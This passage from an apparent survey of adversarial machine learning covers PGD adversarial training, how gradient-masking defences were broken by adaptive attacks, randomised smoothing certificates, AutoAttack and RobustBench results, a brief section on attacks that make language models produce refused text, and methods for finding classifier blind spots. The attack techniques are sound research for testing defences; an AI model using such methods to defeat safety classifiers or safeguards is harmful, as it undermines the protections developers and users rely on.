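$$\mathbf{x}^{t+1} = \Pi\big(\mathbf{x}^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J(\boldsymbol{\theta}, \mathbf{x}^t, y))\big).$$

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
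4. Pull back any pixel that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. This is the projection, written $\Pi$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For example, a pixel might have a value of 100, a budget of 8 and steps of 2. If the random start puts it at 105 and its slope is positive, it moves to 107 and then to 108, since 109 is outside the budget. If the slope then changes sign as the other pixels move, the pixel goes back to 106. Biggio and colleagues had attacked PDF detectors in much the same way in 2013, but using the attack throughout training was new.

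For each training batch, the program runs PGD on every image and then updates the weights using only the altered images. With seven attack steps, an update needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. By a theorem of John Danskin, the gradient at the worst change is the right one for reducing the worst loss if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact, but neither condition holds here. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the loss on altered images fell steadily during training.

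A low loss under PGD guarantees robustness only if PGD comes close to finding the true worst case. A network's loss has many peaks, and a search that climbs the nearest one could miss a much higher one. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different peaks, far apart but all about equally high. The paper conjectures that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but concedes that an isolated higher peak could still exist.

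They also found that robust classification requires a bigger network. The changes the budget allows form a small box around each training image. A boundary that separates the images may cut through many of these boxes, and one that avoids them all has to be more complicated. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks learned well when trained on unaltered images.

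For CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet made ten times wider, trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

With ordinary training, the network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. The last two rows show how much the attacker gains from having the actual weights. Changes computed on an ordinary network hardly transferred.

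On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.3, the network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory, but thought that secure networks were within reach. They published both networks and invited others to attack them. An early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, from about 2020, lists their CIFAR-10 model at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two points below the original estimate.

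### Defences that hid the gradient

Most of the defences published around that time did much worse. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR conference, excluding those with mathematical proofs. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on *gradient masking*, which deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

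| Defence | What it does | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Missing | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress, crop or rebuild the picture | Missing or random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distances from other inputs | Wrong | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units | Random | 0% |
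| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position | Random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a more probable one nearby | Vanishes | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with one from an image generator | Vanishes | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Trains on the worst changes found | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on attacks made for an earlier network | None found | 15% |

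The images and budgets differ between rows, so the table doesn't rank the defences. For example, the 55% is for handwritten digits and the 15% is for CIFAR-10 with half the usual budget.

One of the input transformations rounds each pixel to a few levels. Plotted against the pixel's value, the output looks like a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so the slope is zero and gradient attacks stop. But the rounded picture is nearly the same as the original. The attacker can therefore round the picture when he computes the label and ignore the rounding when he computes the gradient:

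$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f(g(\mathbf{x}))\big|_{\mathbf{x}=\hat{\mathbf{x}}} \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f(\mathbf{x})\big|_{\mathbf{x}=g(\hat{\mathbf{x}})}$$

Here $g$ is the rounding, $f$ is the network and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the current picture. The result is slightly wrong at each iteration, but averaged over many iterations it is good enough. Athalye and colleagues call this *backward pass differentiable approximation*. It also works for other steps that have no useful gradient, as long as the attacker can find a smooth function that resembles them.

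Goodfellow helped design thermometer encoding, a defence motivated by the linear account of adversarial examples. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, which is meant to stop the network from responding in proportion to small changes. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding, because the designers had trained the network against a weak attack. The failure is little evidence about whether linear behaviour causes adversarial examples, since the encoding had disrupted the gradient that attackers relied on and there is no sign that it made the network meaningfully less linear.

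Random defences fail because an attacker can average over the randomness. If the defence resizes every picture by a random amount, a gradient computed for one size may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many random sizes and looks for a change that works for most of them. The paper that proposed random resizing reported 32.8% accuracy, having rejected a more thorough attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

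PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are based on the idea that adversarial examples are improbable pictures, so a generative model can clean them up before classification. This idea resembles Szegedy and colleagues' earlier proposal that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets". On handwritten digits, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the pictures that Defense-GAN's generator can produce. A perfect cleaner would leave these pictures unchanged, so the defence kept 55% accuracy only because its search for the nearest generated picture was inexact and disrupted some of the attacks.

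Gradient masking leaves traces that the designers could have noticed. Attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one step, and an attacker with the weights should beat one without them. If random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none, the gradient is misleading. Allowing larger changes should always do more damage, and with no limit every attack should succeed. Mądry and colleagues found a violation of this last rule in an earlier paper, which reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every picture the same grey, and no classifier can tell grey squares apart. Thermometer encoding failed the test that compares attackers with and without the weights. Changes computed on a different network had reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own attack with full access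 reduced it only to 80%.

Athalye and colleagues concluded that researchers must test a defence with an *adaptive attack*, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the difficulty of defending depends on who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attack and usually wins, but a defender who moves first has to withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A single successful attack could still refute the two defences in the table that have survived so far, since no number of failed attacks proves a defence sound.

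Another approach is to let the classifier decline to answer, which would turn an unknown unknown into a known unknown. A news feature in Communications of the ACM, from about 2019, describes a method by Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel that compares an input with training examples at every layer of the network. An adversarial example tends to resemble several classes in the early layers, so it gets a low credibility score. Chawin Sitawarin, who helped design attacks on the method, said that the method also gave low scores to many inputs that the network had classified correctly. The network's own confidence would not have been enough to decide when to decline, because the network mislabelled some adversarial examples with high confidence. The distance-based detector in the table missed such examples even when the attacker had not tried to evade it.

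### Guarantees from random noise

A certificate proves that no change within a given set can alter the label, which ends the cycle of defence and attack for those changes. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives such a proof, but in the earlier AlexNet example the label was guaranteed only within a distance of about 0.000009. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained far larger distances without analysing the network's layers.

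*Randomised smoothing* builds a new classifier from an existing one. It makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each copy, asks the original classifier to label them all and returns the most common label. Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label has a probability of at most $p_B$. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every altered picture whose distance from the original, in the L2 norm, is less than

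$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For 0.9 it is 1.28 and for 0.1 it is −1.28. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.5$, and the classifier gives 90% of the noisy copies the same label, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The guarantee holds for every classifier, whatever the network looks like inside, because the formula is based on the worst case. The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and altering the picture shifts the whole cloud. The original classifier may divide the cloud among the labels in any way that gives the winner 90%. The winner loses its majority soonest if the boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift, with the winning label on the side the cloud is leaving. Since 90% of the cloud is on the winning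 side, this boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, or 0.64. The winner keeps its majority until the centre crosses the boundary, and any other division would survive at least as large a shift.

Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a deep network, so they are estimated from a sample of noisy copies, and the certificate has a small, stated chance of being wrong. The sample size also limits the radius. With 100,000 copies and an allowed error chance of 1 in 1,000, the radius can be only about 3.8$\sigma$, even if every copy gets the same label. More noise allows larger radii, but it also obscures the object, so the original classifier mislabels more of the copies.

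The certificate in the example is for the L2 norm and doesn't cover the usual max-norm budget of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so a change with an L2 length of 0.64 that is spread evenly over all of them alters each by only about 0.0115, or 3/255. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the guarantee for noise other than Gaussian and uses it against attackers who change the labels of training data.

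### A standard set of attacks

Without a certificate, robust accuracy is measured as the accuracy that remains under attack, so a weak attack makes a defence look strong. Designing an adaptive attack for every new defence takes expert time, and two experts may design different ones. AutoAttack is a compromise that runs four fixed attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and maximise different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it. It changes random squares in the picture and keeps the changes that help.

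An image counts as correctly classified only if it withstands all four of AutoAttack's attacks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show why the combination matters, using an example network that classified 46 of 50 test images correctly. Under ordinary PGD, 29 were still classified correctly. One of AutoAttack's versions of PGD reduced that to 27, and the other fooled the network on one more, so accuracy fell to 52%, compared with 58% under ordinary PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* found a wider gap for one training method with a budget of 8/255, where accuracy was 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

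RobustBench, which started in 2020, ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It accepts only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. These conditions exclude the three ways of hiding a gradient that Athalye and colleagues had described. Croce and colleagues argue that, under these conditions, a fixed set of attacks measures robustness accurately enough in most cases. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy. In the early results, defences from papers at two major conferences, ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020, kept only 0.28% and 0.26% accuracy.

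The rules also exclude defences that depend on randomness, even if they work, so the ranking doesn't cover the whole field. AutoAttack is also too strong to compare ordinary classifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it reduced almost all models without special training to below 10% accuracy, and so used weaker attacks to compare them. The paper also cites a criticism that AutoAttack's changes are large enough for a detector to find easily.

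### Where robust accuracy stands

In the tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with RobustBench, whose newest entries date from 2024, these models are in first place:

| Images | Budget | Leading model | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, max norm | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, L2 norm | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
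| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, max norm | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255, max norm | Swin-L, trained with a method called MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinary networks in the same tables correctly classify 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 76.52% of unaltered ImageNet images, but none under attack. The ImageNet leader is ahead of the next model by 0.12 percentage points, or six images if the test used the 5,000 that RobustBench's instructions suggest. Such a small lead is weak evidence that it is the more robust model.

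On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, the best accuracy under attack rose from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model to 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. Researchers used larger networks and added training images, first unlabelled photographs and later pictures made by generative models. The basic method is still to train on images altered by an attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 2024 record, measured how robust accuracy depends on the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. The curves they fitted to the results level off at about 90%, and getting much closer to that limit by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation. The volunteers in their study also scored about 90%, which puts the leading model about 16 points below a realistic ceiling. This is a single extrapolation from one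 set of small images, and a better training method could change the curves.

No later model had beaten the record by mid-2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the record-holder in first place. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, and the newest dated from 2024. Progress may have stalled because the problem is hard, or researchers may have moved on to other problems and stopped submitting models; the leaderboard doesn't show which. Some of the effort has gone into automating attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI systems can break published defences on their own.

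### Do real attackers play this game?

Many attackers, like the early spammers, have no reason to keep their changes small, so critics have repeatedly asked how relevant robust accuracy against small changes is to security.

In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow called the norm-bounded game a toy, useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, and "not a current, applied security problem". Researchers chose it for convenience, because they can give each altered input the original's label. A real attacker has easier options, such as trying ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, then sending that picture repeatedly. A classifier with 99% accuracy is helpless against this. Goodfellow had also come to prefer a wider definition of adversarial examples, as any inputs designed to cause a mistake. This includes his photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading model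 described only as "material".

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games unconnected with any particular security problem, and had not described what a practical attacker could and could not do. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of computing a subtle pattern for it.

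In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) present three case studies of machine learning systems used in industry. They argue that actual attackers get past these systems with simple tactics, so security staff have more urgent work than defending against gradient attacks. This evidence is weakened by the fact that companies notice clumsy attacks more readily than subtle ones. But an attacker has no reason to use a sophisticated method while a crude one works, so the claim is believable even if the incident records are incomplete.

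Supporters of the game reply that winning it is a minimum requirement. If two pictures look the same to everyone, a sound classifier should give them the same label. An attacker who is allowed to make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails the easy test can't withstand every attack in a harder one. Goodfellow similarly says that the game drew so much attention because defenders found it extremely hard to win despite its simplicity.

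The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The reply is correct about guarantees, since a classifier that can be defeated by a change of 8/255 isn't secure against all changes to a picture. But raising robust accuracy doesn't necessarily make a product safer, because safety depends on what attackers do. Passing the test also gives only limited protection outside its rules. Athalye and colleagues note that training against max-norm changes does little against changes measured in other ways.

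Robust models are usually less accurate on unaltered inputs, so whether they are worth using also depends on how often attacks occur. Goodfellow calculated that one ImageNet defence was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs were adversarial. The same calculation for the current CIFAR-10 leader gives a threshold of about 1.5% if the alternative is the ordinary network in the same table, and about 7% if the alternative is an ordinary network with 99% accuracy. Only attacks within the budget count towards these percentages. If Apruzzese and colleagues are right that hardly anyone makes such attacks, few products would reach even the lower threshold. However, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and a single successful attack on a face-recognition lock may do more harm than many ordinary errors.

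### Language models

Much of the research has since shifted to making language models produce text that their developers want them to refuse. Companies also use classifiers to screen requests to their language models and the models' answers, so an attacker may still need to make a classifier mislabel its input.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the move from image classifiers to language models has made a hard subject harder. For images, everyone can agree that an attack succeeds if the change is within the budget and the label is wrong. Someone attacking a language model can write anything, so there is no natural budget, and the defender has to protect against a much larger set of inputs. People also disagree about which answers are harmful.

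Robustness is also harder to measure in language models. Text consists of separate words or word fragments, so an attacker can't change a word by 8/255 in the direction of the gradient. Automated attacks are therefore weaker than they are on images, and a model that withstands them may still fail against a determined person. Experiments are difficult to repeat because companies change their models and don't publish the weights. Research on images had a fixed limit on changes to the image, public models and an exact score, and still took more than a decade to reach 73.71% on very small pictures. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work on language models could end without meaningful progress.

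## 2017 to 2026: finding unknown unknowns as an objective of its own

Researchers who study attack and defence start with pictures whose labels they know. A hospital or court that buys a classifier usually has thousands of new cases with the classifier's label and confidence for each, but no true labels. It usually can't see the weights or the training data either, and it can pay an expert to check only some of the cases. In a 2017 conference paper, Lakkaraju and colleagues treated this as a search problem and offered what they believed was the first algorithm for finding unknown unknowns.

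### Spending a labelling budget

Their search concerns one label, chosen because wrongly assigning it is costly. In their experiment with cats and dogs that label is "cat", and the pool consists of every test picture that the model labels "cat" with a confidence above 0.65. The searcher may ask the oracle about 20% of the pool. Each question earns

$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[\text{the label is wrong}] - \gamma \times \text{cost}(x).$$

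The first term is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$, set to 0.2, weights the oracle's effort. The effort counts as 1 for every picture, so finding a mistake scores 0.8 and checking a correct label scores −0.2. For texts, the effort rises with length.

If mistakes are rare, most random checks find none. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore assume that biased training data produce mistakes in clusters, like the white dogs, and that the features available to the searcher are detailed enough to tell the clusters apart. If a white dog and a white cat have the same features, no search can do better than chance.

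The program first divides the pool into groups:

1. Describe each picture by the patches of similar pixels it contains.
2. List common combinations of features, such as "contains patch A but not patch B". Each combination covers some of the pictures.
3. Choose the combination that covers the most ungrouped pictures relative to its penalty. The penalty is low if the pictures resemble each other, have similar confidence, differ from the pictures that other combinations cover, and need only a short description.
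4. Repeat until every picture belongs to a group.

The program then has to decide which group to sample from next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler has to divide his coins between the machine that has paid best so far and the machines he has hardly tried. The program draws one picture from each group, and after that always chooses the group with the highest value of

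$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the average reward from group $i$, $n_i$ is the number of pictures checked in that group, and $n$ is the number checked in all groups. The square root is a bonus for groups about which the searcher knows little.

Suppose the program has made 100 checks, including 25 pictures from group A, where it found 10 mistakes, and 4 from group B, where it found 1. Ignoring the oracle's cost, A's value is 0.40 + 0.61 = 1.01 and B's is 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77, so the program samples from B. If the next eight pictures from B are all correctly labelled, B's value falls to 0.97 and the program returns to A.

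Unlike a slot machine, a group runs out of unchecked pictures, so Lakkaraju and colleagues give old results less weight as the group shrinks. For example, a result from when a group had 40 unchecked pictures counts half as much once only 20 remain.

They measured a search by its regret, which is how much less reward it earns than a searcher who always samples from the most promising group. Their method had less regret than four simpler searches on all four collections they tried. Two of those searches looked for the inputs least similar to the training data, which the new method does not use.

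However, the researchers had introduced most of the biases themselves. In three of the four collections, they removed particular groups from the training data, so some clustering of the mistakes was almost certain. In the fourth, they trained on Amazon reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. The complete method still did best on this collection, but a different bandit rule was slightly better at choosing between the groups.

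In the cat-and-dog pool, the program kept choosing white chihuahuas until it had checked them all. This is the right strategy under the formula, because the last chihuahua adds as much to the total as the first.

### What one more mistake is worth

Bansal and Weld had three objections to rewarding every mistake equally. Another white chihuahua earns as much as the first sign of an unrelated blind spot. Five nearly identical mistakes earn as much as five that show how far a blind spot extends. And a freak picture earns as much as one that resembles hundreds of others in the pool. (Lakkaraju and colleagues had already suggested, as an extension, that the reward for one type of mistake could fall once engineers had seen enough examples.)

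Bansal and Weld's own utility function adds up how well the discovered mistakes represent each input in the pool:

$$U(Q) = \sum_{x \in D} c_x \max_{q \in S(Q)} \text{sim}(x, q)$$

$D$ is the pool, $Q$ is the set of inputs the oracle has labelled, $S(Q)$ is the set of mistakes among them, and $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence on input $x$. The similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Only the most similar discovered mistake counts for each input, so a second chihuahua adds little to the total.

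The sum also includes inputs that the classifier labels correctly, so a single mistake among hundreds of ordinary cats can get a high score even if the classifier is right about every input near that mistake.

Finding the best set of inputs to check is intractable, even for someone who knows where all the mistakes are. But the gain from any particular mistake never grows as the searcher finds others. Because of this property, an informed searcher who always takes the largest available gain is guaranteed a fixed fraction of the best possible score. A real searcher doesn't know where the mistakes are, and so multiplies each possible gain by the estimated probability that the input is a mistake. Bansal and Weld start from an estimate based on the classifier's confidence and revise it for each cluster of similar inputs:

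$$\phi = \frac{\lambda\phi_0 + \text{mistakes found in the cluster}}{\lambda + \text{inputs checked in the cluster}}$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the initial estimate, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the estimate change more slowly. With $\phi_0 = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 2$, finding two mistakes in three checks raises the estimate to 0.48.

They tested this greedy search on their own versions of the same four collections:

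| Pool | Gain in utility over the bandit search | Share of the informed searcher's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and subjective sentences about films | 24% | 63% |
| Positive and negative sentences about films | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon book reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

The last column averages 60.9%. The informed searcher also uses the greedy method, so a perfect choice of inputs might score higher. The share was lowest for pictures, perhaps because Bansal and Weld compared them pixel by pixel, and two dogs of the same breed can differ in almost every pixel.

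The greedy search's gains over the bandit search are less impressive than they look, because they are on a measure that the bandit search wasn't trying to maximise. The pictures that the two searches found are more persuasive. In this experiment, the training data contained no black cats, and the goal was to find cats that the classifier had labelled as dogs. The first five mistakes that the bandit search found were mostly similar tabbies near a cage, while the greedy search found a much more varied set.

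### Three objectives side by side

Bansal and Weld wrote that the right utility function depends on how the unknown unknowns will be used. They named attacking a classifier (citing Szegedy and colleagues) and defending it (citing Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy) as uses, but they were writing for someone who wants to understand a classifier that another company supplies.

The two citations are a convenient shorthand, since both papers made adversarial examples and also trained networks on them.

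The objectives themselves are easy to tell apart:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Attack:}\quad & \min_{r}\; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \\
\text{Defence:}\quad & \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] \\
\text{Discovery:}\quad & \max_{Q \subseteq D,\; |Q| \le B}\; \sum_{x \in D} c_x \max_{q \in S(Q)} \text{sim}(x,q)
\end{aligned}$$

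The attack formula is Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest change $r$ that produces the label $l$. The defence formula is Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training. In the discovery formula, $B$ is the maximum number of labels the searcher can request.

| | Attack | Defence | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the searcher chooses | A change to one picture | The network's weights | Which pictures the oracle labels |
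| Inputs within reach | Any valid picture, the closer to the original the better | Pictures within the budget of a training picture | Pictures already in the pool |
| Access to the model | Weights | Weights, and permission to change them | Labels and confidences |
| Source of true labels | Copied from the original | Copied from the original | The oracle, at a cost |
| Success | A small change flips the label | The worst small change does little harm | The mistakes found represent much of the pool |

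The table gives the usual setting for each formula, though attacks can also work without the model's weights. The larger difference is that an attacker can make a misclassified picture, while someone searching a pool has to find one already there. Following the gradient away from a pool picture leads to a picture that nobody has submitted. Researchers have since used small changes to decide which pool pictures to check.

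A successful attack may not produce an unknown unknown. On the boundary between two labels, the classifier gives both the same probability, which can't exceed 0.5 because all the probabilities sum to 1. The smallest change that flips a label moves the input just past the boundary, so the classifier's confidence in its mistake is at most slightly above 0.5, well below the 0.65 threshold.

In the earlier linear example, the right label led by 3 points and each unit of change removed 2, so the label flipped at a length of 1.5. For the classifier to reach a confidence of 0.65 in the wrong label, that label must lead by about 0.62 points, which requires a length of 1.81. This longer change is a worse attack by Szegedy and colleagues' measure, but it is the only one of the two that creates an unknown unknown. Attacks that use the whole budget, such as the fast gradient sign method, often produce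 far more confident mistakes.

### One classifier, two blind spots

An invented example shows how much the three objectives can differ. A classifier labels 1,000 pictures "cat" with high confidence, but 62 of them show dogs. Sixty of those show white dogs, and the other two were taken with a faulty camera that adds a faint checkerboard pattern, which the classifier treats as fur.

| | White dogs | Checkerboard |
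|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the pool | 60 | 2 |
| Change needed to turn a typical, correctly labelled dog photograph into such a mistake (L2 norm) | 20 | 0.5 |

The attacker has a photograph of a black dog and wants the classifier to label it a cat. Adding the checkerboard changes the image one-fortieth as much as whitening the dog would, so the white dogs are no use to him.

The defender trains the network to withstand changes of up to 1. This can remove the checkerboard blind spot, because the pattern is within that limit for every training picture. The training data contain no white dogs, and no picture of a white dog is within the limit of any training picture. Even if training succeeds perfectly, the classifier may still make 60 of its 62 mistakes, and its robust accuracy does not reflect them.

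The auditor wants to know what the classifier will get wrong in use. Suppose the classifier's confidence is always 0.9, and two pictures have a similarity of 0.5 if they are in the same blind spot and 0 otherwise. Under Bansal and Weld's formula, the first white dog is worth 0.9 × (1 + 59 × 0.5) = 27.45, and the first checkerboard picture is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.35. After finding one white dog, the auditor gains only 0.45 from a second, so the checkerboard picture is now worth more. Lakkaraju and colleagues would have given all of these pictures the same reward.

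These values depend on the rules of the search, not on who is searching. An attacker who may submit any picture of a dog can submit an unaltered picture of a white dog.

### Mistakes that the confidence already predicts

A well-calibrated classifier should be wrong on one in ten of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that earlier searches treat such mistakes as discoveries. If the confidence threshold is 0.65, such a classifier is wrong on 35% of its predictions at that threshold. Finding those mistakes may show only that the classifier is working as expected, and its users should already have planned for them.

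They therefore compare the number of mistakes with the number that the confidences predict. Their *standardized discovery ratio* (SDR) is

$$\text{SDR} = \frac{|S|}{\sum_{q \in Q}(1 - c_q)},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of mistakes found. If the oracle checks 50 predictions made at 90% confidence, the denominator is 50 × 0.1 = 5. Finding 5 mistakes gives a ratio of 1, which is no sign of overconfidence. Finding 15 gives a ratio of 3. Small samples need some caution, since chance alone makes the number of mistakes vary by about 2 either way, so 8 mistakes and a ratio of 1.6 would be weak evidence.

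The objection is right about isolated mistakes, but a classifier can have the overall error rate its confidence implies and still have a blind spot. Suppose it makes 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence and misclassifies exactly the 100 white dogs. A random sample of 50 inputs will contain about 5 mistakes and give a ratio of about 1, while a sample of 50 white dogs will contain 50 mistakes and give a ratio of 10. The ratio is therefore most informative when the auditor calculates it separately for each group of similar inputs.

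Maurer and Bennette's own search gives each mistake made with confidence $c$ a reward of $\ln(1/(1-c))$, which is about 1.05 at a confidence of 0.65 and 4.61 at 0.99. To encourage a wider search, it subtracts the average distance from the inputs in the pool to the nearest discovered mistake. They adapted this penalty from the problem of placing warehouses close to customers. The search predicts where the next mistake will be using a small model trained on the oracle's answers instead of cluster averages.

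They ran the searches on 1,000 random samples from each of the four collections, with 100 labels each time. On the two collections of film sentences, where the classifiers were most overconfident just above the threshold, all the searches had similar ratios. The new search usually did best on the book reviews and the pictures, where the classifiers were most overconfident at higher confidence levels. Its median ratio on the pictures was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's search, and 1.6 times that of the bandit search and of a search that checked the least confident predictions first.

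Checking the least confident predictions also beat Bansal and Weld's search on their own utility function in all four collections. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite. Maurer and Bennette attribute their result to a real weakness of the function, which weights a mistake by the confidence of its neighbours rather than its own, so many easy finds near the threshold can outscore a few high-confidence mistakes. The disagreement over which search scores higher is harder to settle, because Maurer and Bennette's printed rule for the greedy search omits the sum over the pool. They may have tested a different search from the one Bansal and Weld proposed.

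### People as searchers

These searches can only find mistakes in the pool they start with. People can find mistakes outside it, as the workers paid for fooling a hate-speech classifier showed. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* approximates the classifier's confident predictions with simple rules and uses a bandit algorithm to choose the rules that seem most likely to fail. Workers then try to invent an example that follows a chosen rule but belongs to a different class. In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk with three datasets, this found unknown unknowns more efficiently than the best earlier method.

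People can invent a sentence much more easily than a photograph, so Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, asked them to describe existing pictures instead. The researchers trained a classifier on three kinds of object and tested it on six, so it had to mislabel the other three. In one example, a similar classifier labelled an aeroplane a bird with 99.9% confidence. For each confident prediction, their program finds the most similar pictures twice, once using the network's features and once using the nouns in people's captions. If the two lists differ, it treats the prediction as suspicious. It then adds the most suspicious pictures to the training data with their correct labels, retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

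Han and colleagues report that this method finds unknown unknowns efficiently and turns some of them into known unknowns, because the retrained classifier is less confident in its remaining mistakes. But the method needs captions for the whole test set, and writing "an aeroplane on a runway" more or less labels the picture. It therefore saves little effort when checking a label is as easy as writing a caption.

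CATS4ML, the public contest that Aroyo and Paritosh described, took place in 2020. Participants searched Open Images, a large public collection of photographs, for images that leading classifiers mislabelled. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* reports 13,000 submissions, which the organisers used to describe typical failures and build a new test set. The contest was for unmanipulated images, so "adversarial" in the title refers to the participants' aim. As with the earlier web-page task, the number of submissions doesn't show how often the classifiers fail.

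### From single mistakes to slices

Someone who has to fix a classifier or decide where to use it needs a description of the inputs it gets wrong, such as "white dogs", and not just a list of mistakes. *Slice discovery* is the search for slices, coherent groups of inputs on which a classifier does badly. It usually starts from a labeled test set, so the mistakes are already known and the task is to find out what they have in common. The classifier's confidence matters less here, because a slice can consist of known unknowns as long as the error rate is high.

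Classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays are a well-known example. Some learned to look for the chest drain that doctors use to treat the condition. They often missed collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, designed a method that finds such slices and names them:

1. Convert every picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They use networks such as CLIP, which gives similar numbers to a picture and a sentence that describes it.
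2. Sort the examples into groups with similar embeddings, true labels and predicted labels.
3. Take the average embedding of a group, subtract the average for the group's most common class, and find the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the data as if each example came from one of several hidden groups $j$:

$$P(z, y, \hat{y}) \propto \sum_j P(j)\, P(z \mid j)\, P(y \mid j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y} \mid j)^{\gamma}$$

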